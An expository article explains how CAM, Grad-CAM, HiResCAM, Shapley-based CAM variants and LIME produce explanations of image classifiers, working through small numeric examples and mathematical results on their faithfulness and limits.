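# Making CAM and LIME explanations of image classifiers more accurate and cheaper to compute

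## How CAM and LIME explain a classifier's decision

Class activation mapping (CAM) and LIME are two methods for showing which parts of an image led a classifier to its decision. An image classifier assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "tiger cat" or "acoustic guitar". Most classifiers today are neural networks with millions of parameters, and nobody can tell why a network made a particular decision just by reading its parameters. CAM uses values from inside the network to produce a heatmap over the image, with stronger colour on the areas it rates as more important. LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", repeatedly hides random parts of the image and records the classifier's output each time. It then estimates how much each part mattered from these outputs, without using the network's internal values.

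*Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015) introduced CAM, and *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME. Both now have large literatures. *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025) counted 21,343 preprints citing the LIME paper by January 2025. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues, 2026) found 57 papers that develop, test or analyse CAM-style maps, excluding those that merely apply an existing method. Here, "CAM family" refers to all methods that produce such maps, and "CAM" alone refers to the original.

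### Inside a convolutional classifier

CAM works on convolutional neural networks. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of numbers, called a filter, across the image. At each position it multiplies the filter's numbers by the pixel values underneath and adds up the products. The sums form a new grid, called the filter's feature map, with high values wherever the image resembles the pattern in the filter. A layer has many filters, and the next layer takes their feature maps as its input. Filters in early layers tend to respond to edges and colours, while those in late layers tend to respond to larger things such as ears or wheels.

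The grids get coarser deeper in the network. In VGG-16, which appears in much of this literature, the last feature maps have 14×14 cells. For a picture 224 pixels wide, each cell corresponds to a patch 16 pixels wide, though its value depends on a much larger area around that patch.

After the last convolutional layer, the network turns its feature maps into one number per class, the class score (or logit). VGG-16 does this with fully connected layers, in which every output depends on every cell of every map. Other networks use global average pooling, which replaces each feature map with the mean of its cells. The class score is then a weighted sum of these means, with one weight for each pair of map and class, learned in training. Finally, the softmax converts the class scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

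A forward pass runs an image through the layers to get the scores. A backward pass runs the calculation in reverse, from one class score towards the image, and yields gradients. The gradient at a value inside the network is the rate at which the class score would change if that value rose slightly. Training uses backward passes to adjust the weights, but an explanation method can use one while leaving the weights unchanged. Passes take up most of the computing time of any of these methods, so it is natural to measure a method's computation by the number of passes it needs.

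### CAM: the same weights, applied before averaging

Write $A^k_{ij}$ for the value in row $i$ and column $j$ of feature map $k$, $Z$ for the number of cells in a map, and $w^c_k$ for the weight that links map $k$ to class $c$. In a network with global average pooling the class score is

$$S^c=\sum_k w^c_k\left(\frac1Z\sum_{i,j}A^k_{ij}\right)=\frac1Z\sum_{i,j}\left(\sum_k w^c_k A^k_{ij}\right).$$

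The two sides differ only in the order of addition. On the left the network averages each map and then weights the averages. On the right the weighting comes first, cell by cell, and the averaging afterwards. The bracket on the right has one value for each cell, and this grid of values is the class activation map:

$$M^c_{ij}=\sum_k w^c_k A^k_{ij}.$$

So the class score is the mean of the map plus a constant (the bias), which Zhou and colleagues set to zero. They also sum the cells instead of averaging them as in the formula above, which changes only the scale of the score.

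Suppose a network ends in just two feature maps of 2×2 cells:

$$A^1=\begin{pmatrix}4&2\\0&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad A^2=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\4&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

Their means are 2 and 1. If the weights for "cat" are 3 and −1, the cat score is 3×2 − 1×1 = 5. The same weights applied to the maps themselves give

$$M^{\text{cat}}=3A^1-A^2=\begin{pmatrix}12&6\\-4&6\end{pmatrix},$$

and the mean of these four cells is again 5. The top-left quarter of the image contributed most to the score, and the bottom-left quarter counted against it. Weights of −1 and 4 for "dog" give a dog score of 2 and a quite different map, with 16 in the bottom-left cell and negative values elsewhere. With only these two classes, the softmax turns scores of 5 and 2 into probabilities of about 95% and 5%.

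To display the result, software stretches the small grid to the size of the photograph. The arithmetic is exact up to that point, but stretching the grid assumes that each cell's value comes only from the pixels directly beneath it. The value actually depends on a wider area of the photograph.

CAM requires a network in which global average pooling and a single layer of weights follow the last convolution, and many networks are not built that way. Zhou and colleagues therefore rebuilt AlexNet, VGG and GoogLeNet. They removed the fully connected layers (and some convolutional layers, to keep the maps at 13×13 or 14×14 cells), added a new convolutional layer and the pooling, and trained the resulting networks further on 1.3 million images. Top-5 error, the share of images whose true class is not among the network's five best guesses, rose by 0.8 percentage points for VGG and 1.9 for GoogLeNet.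 For AlexNet it rose by 6.8 points, which they reduced to 1.4 by adding two more convolutional layers. These losses are modest, but a heatmap from a rebuilt network explains only that network's decisions, so it does not show why the original VGG made a certain mistake.

### Grad-CAM: averaged gradients in place of the weights

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, removed the restriction. Their method needs a weight for each feature map, just as CAM does, but gets it from a backward pass. With $y^c$ for the class score before the softmax,

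$$\alpha^c_k=\frac1Z\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}},\qquad L^c=\mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_k\alpha^c_kA^k\right).$$

The first formula takes the gradient of the class score with respect to each cell of map $k$ and averages these gradients. The second adds up the maps, using these averages as weights. ReLU keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero.

The gradient of the score with respect to the feature maps exists as long as every step between them is differentiable, which is true of any network trained by gradient descent. Those steps can include fully connected layers or even a language model that writes a caption for the picture. The network needs no rebuilding or retraining. The computation takes one forward pass and part of a backward pass, since the gradients have to be computed only as far back as the last convolutional layer.

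On a network that does have global average pooling, Grad-CAM gives back CAM. In the example above, raising any cell of $A^1$ by 1 raises the mean of that map by a quarter and the cat score by 0.75. All four gradients are therefore 0.75, and so is their average. For $A^2$ the average is −0.25. The heatmap is

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\left(0.75A^1-0.25A^2\right)=\begin{pmatrix}3&1.5\\0&1.5\end{pmatrix},$$

which is a quarter of the CAM result with the negative cell set to zero. Selvaraju and colleagues write in their main text that the two sets of weights are equal, while the derivation in their appendix shows them equal up to the factor $1/Z$, here a quarter. Nothing hangs on this in practice, because display software rescales the heatmap anyway.

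When fully connected layers follow the feature maps, each cell has its own gradient. Suppose the gradients of the cat score are 3, 1, 1 and −1 over the four cells of $A^1$ (reading along the rows), and 0, 0, −2 and −2 over those of $A^2$. The averages are 1 and −1, and the heatmap has 4 and 2 in the top row and 0 and 2 in the bottom row. A map no longer has a single true weight, and the average used in its place can be misleading. In this example, the bottom-right cell gets a 2 in the heatmap although both gradients at that position are negative.

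Selvaraju and colleagues added the ReLU because negative cells probably belong to other classes in the picture. They tested this choice by drawing boxes around the highlighted areas and comparing them with boxes that people had drawn around the objects. Removing the ReLU raised the error rate from 59.65% to 74.98%. The method works on any convolutional layer, but in their examples the maps got worse at earlier layers, whose filters respond to local detail and carry less information about the class. To show finer detail than 14×14 cells, they multiply the enlarged heatmap by a pixel-level picture of gradients from an older technique, guided backpropagation, and call the result Guided Grad-CAM.

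Later CAM methods mostly keep the weighted sum and change where the weights come from. A vision transformer has no feature maps of this kind. It cuts the image into square patches and represents each one with a list of numbers called a patch token. CAM-style methods for transformers replace the feature maps with these tokens, or with the attention values that link them to the class output. Eshghi and colleagues stress that this is a substantive change, because convolution ties each value to its neighbourhood, whereas attention carries information between distant patches.

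### LIME: hiding regions and fitting a linear model

LIME needs less access to the classifier than CAM does. It only has to submit images and get probabilities back, so it works on convolutional networks, transformers and random forests. It relies on the idea that a complicated model may behave simply in the neighbourhood of one image. LIME samples that neighbourhood and fits the samples with a simple model, called the surrogate model, whose weights people can read.

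The steps below follow the LIME software that most people run, which *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021) describes. The method in the original LIME paper differs in several details, and "LIME" in a published comparison can mean either version.

LIME first divides the image into superpixels, connected patches of similar pixels, and treats each patch as a unit. It doesn't use single pixels because there are too many of them and hiding one hardly ever changes a classifier's output. The default method for making superpixels is quickshift, from *Quick Shift and Kernel Methods for Mode Seeking* (Vedaldi and Soatto, 2008). Quickshift treats every pixel as a point with five coordinates, three for colour and two for position. It estimates how crowded the space around each point is, then links each pixel to the nearest pixel in a more crowded spot. These links join the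 pixels into trees, and cutting every link above a certain length splits the trees into superpixels. The documentation of VLFeat, an open-source vision library, lists two settings that affect the result, the size of the neighbourhood used to estimate crowding and the longest link allowed, so users can't set the number of superpixels directly.

SLIC, the usual alternative, does allow that. In the version by Achanta, Shaji and colleagues (2011), in *SLIC Superpixels Compared to State-of-the-art Superpixel Methods*, the user chooses a number $k$, and the algorithm places $k$ centres on a regular grid with spacing $S=\sqrt{N/k}$, where $N$ is the number of pixels. For a 224×224 image and 100 superpixels the spacing is about 22 pixels. Each pixel joins the nearest centre, each centre moves to the mean colour and position of its members, and about ten rounds of this are enough. "Nearest" combines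 a distance in colour, $d_c$, with a distance in the image, $d_s$:

$$D=\sqrt{d_c^2+m^2\left(\frac{d_s}{S}\right)^2}.$$

A large $m$ produces compact, almost square patches, and lowering it makes them more ragged but lets them follow the outlines in the picture more closely. A final pass attaches stray pixels to a neighbouring patch. On a standard set of photographs with hand-drawn outlines, Achanta and colleagues found that SLIC's borders matched 82% of the true edges and quickshift's matched 79%. The two methods differ more in how much control they give.

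To create each new sample, LIME masks superpixels at random. Each superpixel independently has a 50% chance of being filled with its own mean colour and otherwise stays as it is. (Ribeiro and colleagues greyed out the hidden regions, and the software also accepts a fixed colour such as black.) The classifier then computes the altered image's probability of belonging to the class being explained. According to its documentation, the LIME package uses 1,000 samples by default and sends them to the classifier in batches of ten, so one explanation requires 1,000 forward passes and no backward pass.

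Not all samples count equally. LIME gives each one a weight that falls with its distance from the original image:

$$\pi=\exp\left(-\frac{(1-\sqrt{v})^2}{2\nu^2}\right),$$

where $v$ is the fraction of superpixels still visible and $\nu$, the kernel width, is 0.25 by default. The expression $1-\sqrt v$ is the cosine distance between the mask and a mask that hides nothing. The size of the superpixels does not enter into it, nor does how different the altered image looks. Only the number of hidden regions matters.

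The "local" neighbourhood in which LIME studies the classifier consists of images with about half their superpixels hidden, and those with fewer hidden get somewhat more weight. In an example from Garreau and Mardaoui, the image has 72 superpixels, and each is hidden with probability one half. On average 36 are hidden, and in 95% of samples the number falls roughly between 28 and 44. A sample with exactly half its superpixels hidden gets a weight of 0.50, and a sample with fewer than a quarter hidden almost never appears among a thousand.

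The software then fits the surrogate model by weighted ridge regression. Let $y_i$ be the classifier's probability for sample $i$, and let $z_{ij}$ be 1 if superpixel $j$ is visible in that sample and 0 if it is hidden. LIME looks for the weights $\beta$ that minimize

$$\sum_i\pi_i\left(y_i-\beta_0-\sum_j\beta_jz_{ij}\right)^2+\lambda\lVert\beta\rVert^2.$$

The first part penalizes errors in predicting the classifier's output, most of all on samples close to the original image. The second part discourages large weights, with $\lambda=1$ by default. It has little effect with 1,000 samples and about 100 superpixels. The original paper instead used lasso to select a handful of superpixels, then ordinary regression to weight them.

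Finally, LIME displays the superpixels with the largest positive weights, five by default. Ribeiro and colleagues displayed up to ten. In one of their examples, Google's Inception network mistook an acoustic guitar for an electric one, and the superpixels that supported "electric guitar" lay on the fretboard. This makes the mistake seem understandable, since both kinds of guitar have a fretboard.

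Suppose a photograph of a dog is split into three superpixels (head, body and background), and the classifier's probability for "dog" depends on which of them are visible, as follows.

| Head | Body | Background | Probability of "dog" | Weight of the sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| visible | visible | visible | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| visible | visible | hidden | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| visible | hidden | visible | 0.60 | 0.76 |
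| hidden | visible | visible | 0.30 | 0.76 |
| visible | hidden | hidden | 0.60 | 0.24 |
| hidden | visible | hidden | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| hidden | hidden | visible | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| hidden | hidden | hidden | 0.10 | 0.0003 |

With each row counted once and the ridge penalty left out, the weighted regression gives

$$0.037+0.577\,(\text{head})+0.277\,(\text{body})+0.001\,(\text{background}).$$

LIME would colour the head first and the body second, and it correctly gives the background almost no weight. The surrogate predicts 0.892 for the untouched photograph, while the true value is 0.90. They differ because the classifier is not quite additive. The head adds 0.6 to the probability when the body is visible and 0.5 when it is not, but a linear model can give the head only one weight. The fitted weight is 0.577, nearer to 0.6, because samples with more of the picture visible count more in the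 fit. With 1,000 samples, the ridge penalty would shrink the two larger weights by about one percent.

Three superpixels allow only eight masks, so a thousand samples would include each mask about 125 times. But 72 superpixels allow more than $10^{21}$ masks, so each run samples only a tiny fraction of them, and different runs sample different masks.

CAM and LIME also explain slightly different quantities. CAM and Grad-CAM maps usually explain the class score before the softmax, whereas LIME fits the probability after it. The probability of "cat" falls when the score for "dog" rises, so a region that lowers the dog score without affecting the cat score can get a high weight in LIME's explanation of "cat" but remain blank in the CAM heatmap. This is one reason the two methods can disagree about an image even when both are correct.

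### Known weaknesses and the meanings of "accurate"

Heatmaps of the CAM family are coarse. Selvaraju and colleagues show a case in which a 14×14 grid misses bicycles because their frames are too thin. The averaged weights can also highlight areas that did not raise the score. For LIME, Knab and colleagues sort the published complaints into five groups: samples that do not represent the neighbourhood of the image, a surrogate that fits the classifier badly, displays that users find hard to interpret, results that vary between runs, and long running times (about ten minutes per image for Inception in 2016). LIME's result also depends on how the image is divided into superpixels and on what replaces them, and LIME cannot explain some behaviour at all. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro". The sepia covers the whole image, so no set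 of regions can explain the label.

Much of the research since then aims to make explanations more "accurate", a word that covers three different properties. An explanation may be faithful, meaning that it marks what the classifier actually used. It may match the object, highlighting the area a person would outline, which researchers call localization. Or it may be useful to someone who has to act on it, such as by deciding whether to rely on a prediction.

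An experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues shows that a faithful explanation can fail on localization. They deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On new photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like. Snow was a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but isn't what the classifier is meant to use. A faithful explanation of a "wolf" prediction has to mark the snow, so it fails on localization because the animal is elsewhere in the picture. A heatmap centred on the animal would score well on localization but hide the classifier's reliance on snow.

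Localization is the easiest of the three to measure, because people can draw the outlines once and use them to score any number of methods. An early result showed its limits. When Selvaraju and colleagues replaced the gradients in their formula with their absolute values, the localization error fell slightly, from 59.65% to 58.19%. They still kept the original formula, because the new maps looked a bit worse to them and most of the test images contained only one class of object. The test could therefore hardly measure whether a map for "cat" avoids highlighting a dog in the same image.

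Faithfulness is harder to test, because nobody knows exactly what an ordinary network used to make its decision, so researchers test it indirectly. Selvaraju and colleagues slid a patch over each image, recorded how far the class score fell at each position, and compared the resulting map with the heatmap. Over 2,510 images, the average rank correlation was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.208 for CAM, where 1 would mean identical rankings. They conclude that Grad-CAM is more faithful. That may well be right, but 0.254 is a weak correlation, and the reference map changed with the size of the patch in their own trials.

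Usefulness and faithfulness conflict to some degree. As Selvaraju and colleagues remark, a complete description of the network would be perfectly faithful, but no one could understand it. Every method therefore leaves out some information to make the explanation understandable. LIME computes a weight for each of 72 superpixels but by default shows only the top five, all in the same way, so a viewer cannot tell from the picture whether the sixth was almost as important as the fifth or did not matter at all.

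## What mathematical analysis shows about the two methods

If a simple classifier reaches a decision by adding up contributions from different parts of an image, those contributions are the correct explanation, and we can use algebra to check whether CAM or LIME reproduces them.

### Heatmaps that add up to the class score

The class score is the mean of the CAM map's cells plus the bias, so dividing each cell by the number of cells gives values that add up to the score, apart from the bias. In the earlier cat example, the cells 12, 6, −4 and 6 become 3, 1.5, −1 and 1.5, which add up to the cat score of 5. Each value is its cell's share of the score, relative to a baseline where all feature maps are zero. Grad-CAM produces the same four values on this network, but its ReLU then removes the −1, so the displayed values add up to 6.

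On other networks Grad-CAM generally loses the property altogether. Suppose that the last feature maps feed into one fully connected layer, which has a separate weight for every cell of every map. The gradient of the score at a cell is then simply that cell's weight. The earlier example with unequal gradients fits this case, with weights of 3, 1, 1 and −1 for the cells of $A^1$ and 0, 0, −2 and −2 for those of $A^2$. Multiplying each value by its weight and adding the two maps gives the true contributions. They differ from the Grad-CAM map, shown here before the ReLU:

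$$\text{true}=\begin{pmatrix}12&2\\-8&-2\end{pmatrix},\qquad \text{Grad-CAM}=\begin{pmatrix}4&2\\-4&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

Both sets of cells add up to the class score of 4, but Grad-CAM's do so only because two errors happen to cancel. It assigns 8 to $A^1$, whose true contribution is 12, and −4 to $A^2$, whose true contribution is −8. In general, Grad-CAM's total for a feature map is off by the number of cells times the covariance between weights and values. Individual cells are wrong even in this example, where the overall total is correct. Grad-CAM assigns 2 to the bottom-right cell, which actually lowered the score by 2.

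Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, trace this error to the averaging step. With one weight per map, Grad-CAM can only copy a feature map's pattern of highs and lows or reverse all its signs. Their method, HiResCAM, skips the averaging and multiplies each value by its own gradient:

$$H^c_{ij}=\sum_k\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\,A^k_{ij}.$$

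This gives the true contributions in the example and in any network where a single fully connected layer follows the last convolution, whatever weights the network learned in training. Draelos and Carin compare the result with linear regression. In $y=w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, the weights describe the model in general, while the products $w_1x_1$ and $w_2x_2$ show how much each input contributed in a particular case.

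How far the guarantee reaches depends on how the network ends.

| Layers after the last convolution | CAM | Grad-CAM | HiResCAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global average pooling, then one layer of weights (ResNet, GoogLeNet, DenseNet) | exact | exact | exact |
| One fully connected layer over all cells | not available | not exact | exact |
| Several fully connected layers (VGG-16) | not available | no guarantee | no guarantee |

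"Exact" here means before any ReLU and up to a constant factor. The middle row is the only one where HiResCAM is exact and differs from Grad-CAM, and few standard networks belong there. To compare the two methods, Draelos and Carin had to build variants of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 without the pooling, because all three methods give the same map on the originals. They report that Grad-CAM's average distance from the true map ranged from 0.63 to 3.03 across 20 classes and two networks. HiResCAM's was always 0, which follows from the proof that the true map for these networks is the HiResCAM map. For sensitive uses, they advise choosing a network from the first two rows. That is only possible before a classifier is trained, so it doesn't help someone who has to explain an existing VGG-16.

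### Colour in places the network cannot see

Averaging can even put colour on parts of an image that have no influence on the score. Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, proved this for a small network. It has one convolutional layer with $V$ filters, a ReLU, a pooling step that keeps the largest value in each small block, and one linear layer that computes the class score. The authors set to zero all weights that connect the lower half of the pooled maps to the score. Apart from a thin strip at the border, the lower half of the image then cannot affect the result. They draw the filters and the remaining weights at random from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $\tau^2$, as in a network before training. For every cell, in either half, the expected Grad-CAM value then satisfies

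$$\mathbb E\left[L_{ij}\right]\;\ge\;\frac{V-20}{\sqrt V}\,\sqrt{\frac{h'w'}{16\pi}}\;\frac{\tau^2}{hw}\,\lVert m\rVert .$$

Here $h\times w$ is the size of the feature maps before pooling, and $h'\times w'$ is their size afterwards. The last factor, $\lVert m\rVert$, measures the brightness of the image patch under the cell. With more than 20 filters, the bound is positive unless the patch is completely black.

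Grad-CAM's weight for a feature map is an average of final-layer weights, half of them zero and the rest random, so the average is random with mean 0. The weighted sum of the maps at any cell also has mean 0. The ReLU replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, which makes the mean positive. This happens in the unseen half too, because Grad-CAM applies one weight to the whole map. The number 20 is an artifact of Chebyshev's inequality, a general and rather loose bound on how far a random quantity strays from its mean. The exact expression at the start of the proof is positive for any number of filters.

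Before the ReLU, the expected Grad-CAM value is zero everywhere. The proof implies that random colour appears as strongly in the unseen half as in the seen half wherever the image is equally bright. The theorem therefore gives no reason to think that Grad-CAM prefers unseen areas.

Nobody needs to explain an untrained network, but Taimeskhanov and colleagues give two reasons why the result still matters: under certain conditions networks stay close to their random starting point during training, and a single final layer has been common since ResNet. The second reason is weak. ResNet averages each feature map before its final layer, so it has only one weight per map and cannot ignore the lower half in this way, and Grad-CAM gives an exact map for it. Better evidence comes from a larger network that they trained with a blocked area, where Grad-CAM again coloured that area. Any method that uses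 one coefficient per feature map can make the same error, including Grad-CAM++, XGrad-CAM, Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM.

HiResCAM leaves the unseen area blank, but on that trained network it also blanks out pixels that can affect the score. The bottom 24% of the image has no influence on the score, yet HiResCAM blanks out the bottom 61%. The pixels in between, more than a third of the picture, can affect the score because convolution carries information from them up into cells that the final layers use. The exactness in the table above applies only to the cells of the last feature maps, so a map can be right about those cells and still mislead a viewer about the pixels.

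### Gradient saturation

The gradients are constants when there is a single final layer. With more layers, they depend on the image and can be zero for very important features.

Imagine a network that recognizes a cat by its ears. Let $a_1$ and $a_2$ be 1 if the left and the right ear are visible and 0 if not, and let two further layers compute the score

$$y=1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-a_1-a_2).$$

Suppose a classifier's score is 0 for an image without ears, 1 with one ear, and still 1 with two. In a photograph with both ears, slightly strengthening or weakening either ear's signal leaves the score at 1, so both gradients are zero. Grad-CAM and HiResCAM would each produce a blank map, although the ears account for the entire score. This effect, called gradient saturation, is a simple example of why HiResCAM has no guarantee on networks with several fully connected layers.

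Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Score-CAM*, object to gradients because a gradient measures how sensitive the score is to a small change, not how much a feature contributed. Their method uses each feature map as a mask on the image and takes the resulting score as the map's weight. Ablation-CAM instead sets one feature map at a time to zero and records the drop in the score. Both methods need a forward pass for every feature map, which means 512 passes for the last layer of VGG-16. Ablation-CAM also fails on the cat, because removing one ear leaves the other and the score does not change. Integrated Grad-CAM adds up gradients along a path of inputs instead of relying on a single point. Eshghi and colleagues note that this requires extra gradient computations and that the result depends on the choice of path.

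The softmax is another place where gradients can vanish. Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, works out what happens when Grad-CAM explains a class's probability instead of its class score. Write $E_c$ for the ordinary Grad-CAM map of class $c$ before the ReLU, and $p_c$ for the probability of that class. The map for the probability is

$$E^{\text{prob}}_c=p_c\sum_{k\ne c}p_k\,(E_c-E_k).$$

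The map for the probability subtracts the maps of rival classes, which removes areas that support both the class and its rivals. This can help, as in a photograph of a cat and a boxer dog where ordinary Grad-CAM for "tiger cat" also highlighted the dog, but the map for the probability did not.

The factors $p_k$ cause the problem because they shrink towards zero as the network becomes certain. In one of Cai's examples, ResNet-18 gives "axolotl" a probability above $1-10^{-15}$, and the map for the probability misses the animal. Rescaling a heatmap would normally undo a small factor, but most networks use single-precision arithmetic, which rounds such a probability to 1 and destroys the signal. Cai instead explains the sum $y^c+\ln p_c$. The logarithm preserves the comparison with rival classes, and the class score prevents the map from vanishing when the rivals' probabilities are close to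 zero.

### Weights derived from the Shapley value

Most CAM methods choose their weights by plausible rules of thumb. A few researchers have tried to derive them from the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players who produced it. Let $v(S)$ be the result that a group $S$ achieves on its own. The Shapley value of player $i$ is the average amount by which the result rises when $i$ joins, taken over all orders in which $n$ players could arrive:

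$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\not\ni i}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

The Shapley value is the only rule for dividing a game's result among its players that meets all four of these conditions. A player who never changes the result gets nothing. Players with identical effects get equal shares. The shares add up to $v(\text{all})-v(\text{none})$, the result with every player minus the result with none. If a game is the sum of two games, each player's share is the sum of their shares in both.

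In the cat example, whichever ear is added first contributes 1 and the other contributes 0, so each gets ½. The same calculation applies to the earlier table for the dog photograph, with the three regions as the players and the probability of "dog" as the result. The head gets 0.55, the body 0.25 and the background 0. These sum to 0.80, the difference between the probability for the whole photograph (0.90) and the probability with everything hidden (0.10).

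The conditions do not determine what the players are or what it means for a player to be absent, so researchers have made different choices.

Jung and Oh (2021), in *Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping*, treat the feature maps as players and the class score as the result. An absent map has all its values set to zero, and each map's Shapley value becomes its weight in the heatmap. Calculating these values exactly is infeasible because 512 maps can form more than $10^{154}$ groups. Jung and Oh's method, LIFT-CAM, approximates the Shapley values in a single backward pass. It uses an older technique called DeepLIFT, which compares the network's values for the image with those for a reference, here the network with all feature maps at zero. At each nonlinear step, DeepLIFT replaces the gradient with the average slope between the two. In the cat example, the ReLU's input goes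 from 1 without ears to −1 with both, and its output goes from 1 to 0. The average slope is ½, whereas the gradient was 0, so each ear gets its correct share of ½.

LIFT-CAM's weights add up to the difference between the actual score and the score with all maps at zero. Jung and Oh also prove that these weights exactly equal the Shapley values when the layers after the feature maps are linear, as in ResNet. VGG-16 has nonlinear layers there, so they compared each method's weights with Shapley values estimated from 10,000 random orders of arrival, on 500 images from each of three datasets. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for two sets of weights in the same proportions. LIFT-CAM scored 0.92 to 0.98, Ablation-CAM 0.89 to 0.97, Grad-CAM 0.40 to 0.49, and Score-CAM below 0.20. Ablation-CAM's high scores suggest that complete redundancy, as with the two ears, is rare among VGG-16's last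 feature maps.

These results concern the weights, and a heatmap built from them need not add up to anything. In the earlier network with global average pooling, the Shapley values of the two maps are 3×2 = 6 and −1×1 = −1, which correctly add up to the cat score of 5. LIFT-CAM multiplies each by its whole feature map:

$$6A^1-A^2=\begin{pmatrix}24&12\\-4&12\end{pmatrix}.$$

The mean of these cells is 11, not 5. CAM's weights of 3 and −1 apply to each unit of activation, whereas a Shapley value already includes how active the map is, so multiplying the map by its Shapley value counts the activation twice. On networks where LIFT-CAM's weights equal the Shapley values, its heatmap therefore differs from CAM's, which is exact. Grad-CAM's weights are also per unit of activation and would not match the Shapley values even where its heatmap is right, so their low similarity to those values does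 not prove that the heatmap is wrong.

Cai avoids the double counting by making the positions in the grid the players. An absent position has the value zero in every feature map. To get a formula that does not require testing every group, Cai approximates the result by a Taylor expansion, which predicts a function's values from its derivatives at one point, here the complete feature maps. An expansion with first derivatives only yields HiResCAM, and averaging its gradients over each map yields Grad-CAM. ShapleyCAM adds the second derivatives. With $g$ for the gradients and $H$ for the matrix of second derivatives (the Hessian), the share of position $j$ becomes

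$$\phi_j=\sum_k\left(g^k_j-\tfrac12\,(HA)^k_j\right)A^k_j .$$

Computing this takes one extra backward pass. ShapleyCAM then averages the term in brackets over each feature map, as Grad-CAM does. As a result, it loses the Shapley property it started from, unless global average pooling follows the feature maps. ShapleyCAM-H, a variant that skips the averaging, keeps the property.

The derivation usefully puts two existing methods in a common framework, but it has a weakness as a repair. A Taylor expansion is reliable close to the complete feature maps, while Shapley values also depend on the score when most positions are absent. In the cat example, every derivative of the score is zero, so an expansion of any order assigns both ears a value of zero. Moreover, if the later layers consist of ReLUs, pooling and weighted sums, the class score is piecewise linear and its second derivatives are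 zero almost everywhere. The correction can then come only from the logarithm of the probability, which Cai includes in the quantity being explained. As this analysis would suggest, the correction changes little in practice. When Cai gave ResNet-50 only the area each method highlighted in 50,000 ImageNet photographs, the average loss of confidence was 13.84% with Grad-CAM and 13.85% with ShapleyCAM.

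### What LIME converges to

LIME's weights differ between runs because its samples are random, but Garreau and Mardaoui proved that the weights converge to fixed values as the number of samples grows. These values depend on the classifier, the image, the superpixels, the replacement colour and the kernel width.

They also give a number of samples that is certain to be enough. For a classifier that outputs probabilities, LIME's weights lie within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the limit with probability at least $1-\eta$ if

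$$n\ge\frac{2^{21}\,d^{7}\,e^{4/\nu^2}}{\varepsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{8d}{\eta},$$

where $d$ is the number of superpixels and $\nu$ the kernel width. Doubling the number of superpixels multiplies this figure by at least 128. With 72 superpixels, the default kernel width, an error of 0.1 and 95% probability, it comes to about $10^{50}$ samples, against the software's default of 1,000. No one should conclude that LIME needs that many. The bound is sufficient, not necessary, and Garreau and Mardaoui themselves call it poor when there are many superpixels or the kernel is narrow. In their tests on simple classifiers, 1,000 samples came close to the predicted limits. How many samples LIME needs on a real network is a question for repeated runs.

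The formula for the limit is long, but it becomes simple for a very wide kernel, when all samples count equally. The weight of superpixel $j$ is then

$$\beta_j=2\,\bigl(\mathbb E[f\mid\text{region }j\text{ present}]-\mathbb E[f]\bigr),$$

where $f$ is the classifier's output and $\mathbb E$ the average over all masks. Half of all masks show region $j$, so this is the same as the average output with the region visible minus the average output with it hidden. For the head in the dog example, the two averages are 0.75 and 0.20, and the weight is 0.55. The default kernel gave 0.577, because with only three regions the sample weights matter. With 72 regions they matter far less. Their effect is roughly as if each region were visible with a probability of 51% instead of 50%, so the simple formula is a good guide to the default settings too.

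The body's weight is 0.25, and both numbers happen to equal the Shapley values in this simple example. Wide-kernel LIME and the Shapley value both average the changes in output when a region joins a group of others, but they weight the groups differently. The Shapley value gives every group size the same total weight, whereas LIME gives every mask the same weight, and nearly all masks show about half the regions. The two results differ greatly when a classifier needs several regions at once.

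### Objects that span several superpixels

Garreau and Mardaoui analyze LIME using a shape detector, an artificial classifier that outputs 1 if all pixels in a certain shape are brighter than a threshold and 0 otherwise. If LIME paints hidden regions black and the shape lies within one superpixel, LIME correctly gives that superpixel a weight of 1 and all others a weight of 0.

Now let the shape extend over $p$ superpixels. The detector responds only if all of them are visible, which happens in a fraction $1/2^p$ of the masks. Among the masks that show one particular piece, the fraction is $1/2^{p-1}$. The formula gives each piece a weight of

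$$2\left(\frac1{2^{p-1}}-\frac1{2^p}\right)=\frac1{2^{p-1}},$$

and every other superpixel still gets 0. On images of handwritten digits, with default settings apart from the black replacement, LIME's actual weights were close to this prediction.

| Superpixels that share the shape | LIME weight of each | Sum of LIME weights | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
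| 4 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.002 | 0.02 | 0.1 |

LIME divides the importance evenly among the relevant superpixels, which Garreau and Mardaoui find reasonable. But with more than two relevant superpixels, the weights add up to less than the change in output, unlike Shapley values and the values of CAM's cells. With five or more, they add up to less than half of it. A weight of 0.125 can therefore belong to a region of minor importance or to one of four superpixels that the classifier needs. With ten, a thousand random masks show the complete shape about once on average, so the ranking depends largely on chance. A superpixel that contains only a few pixels of the shape also gets the same weight as a neighbour that contains all the rest.

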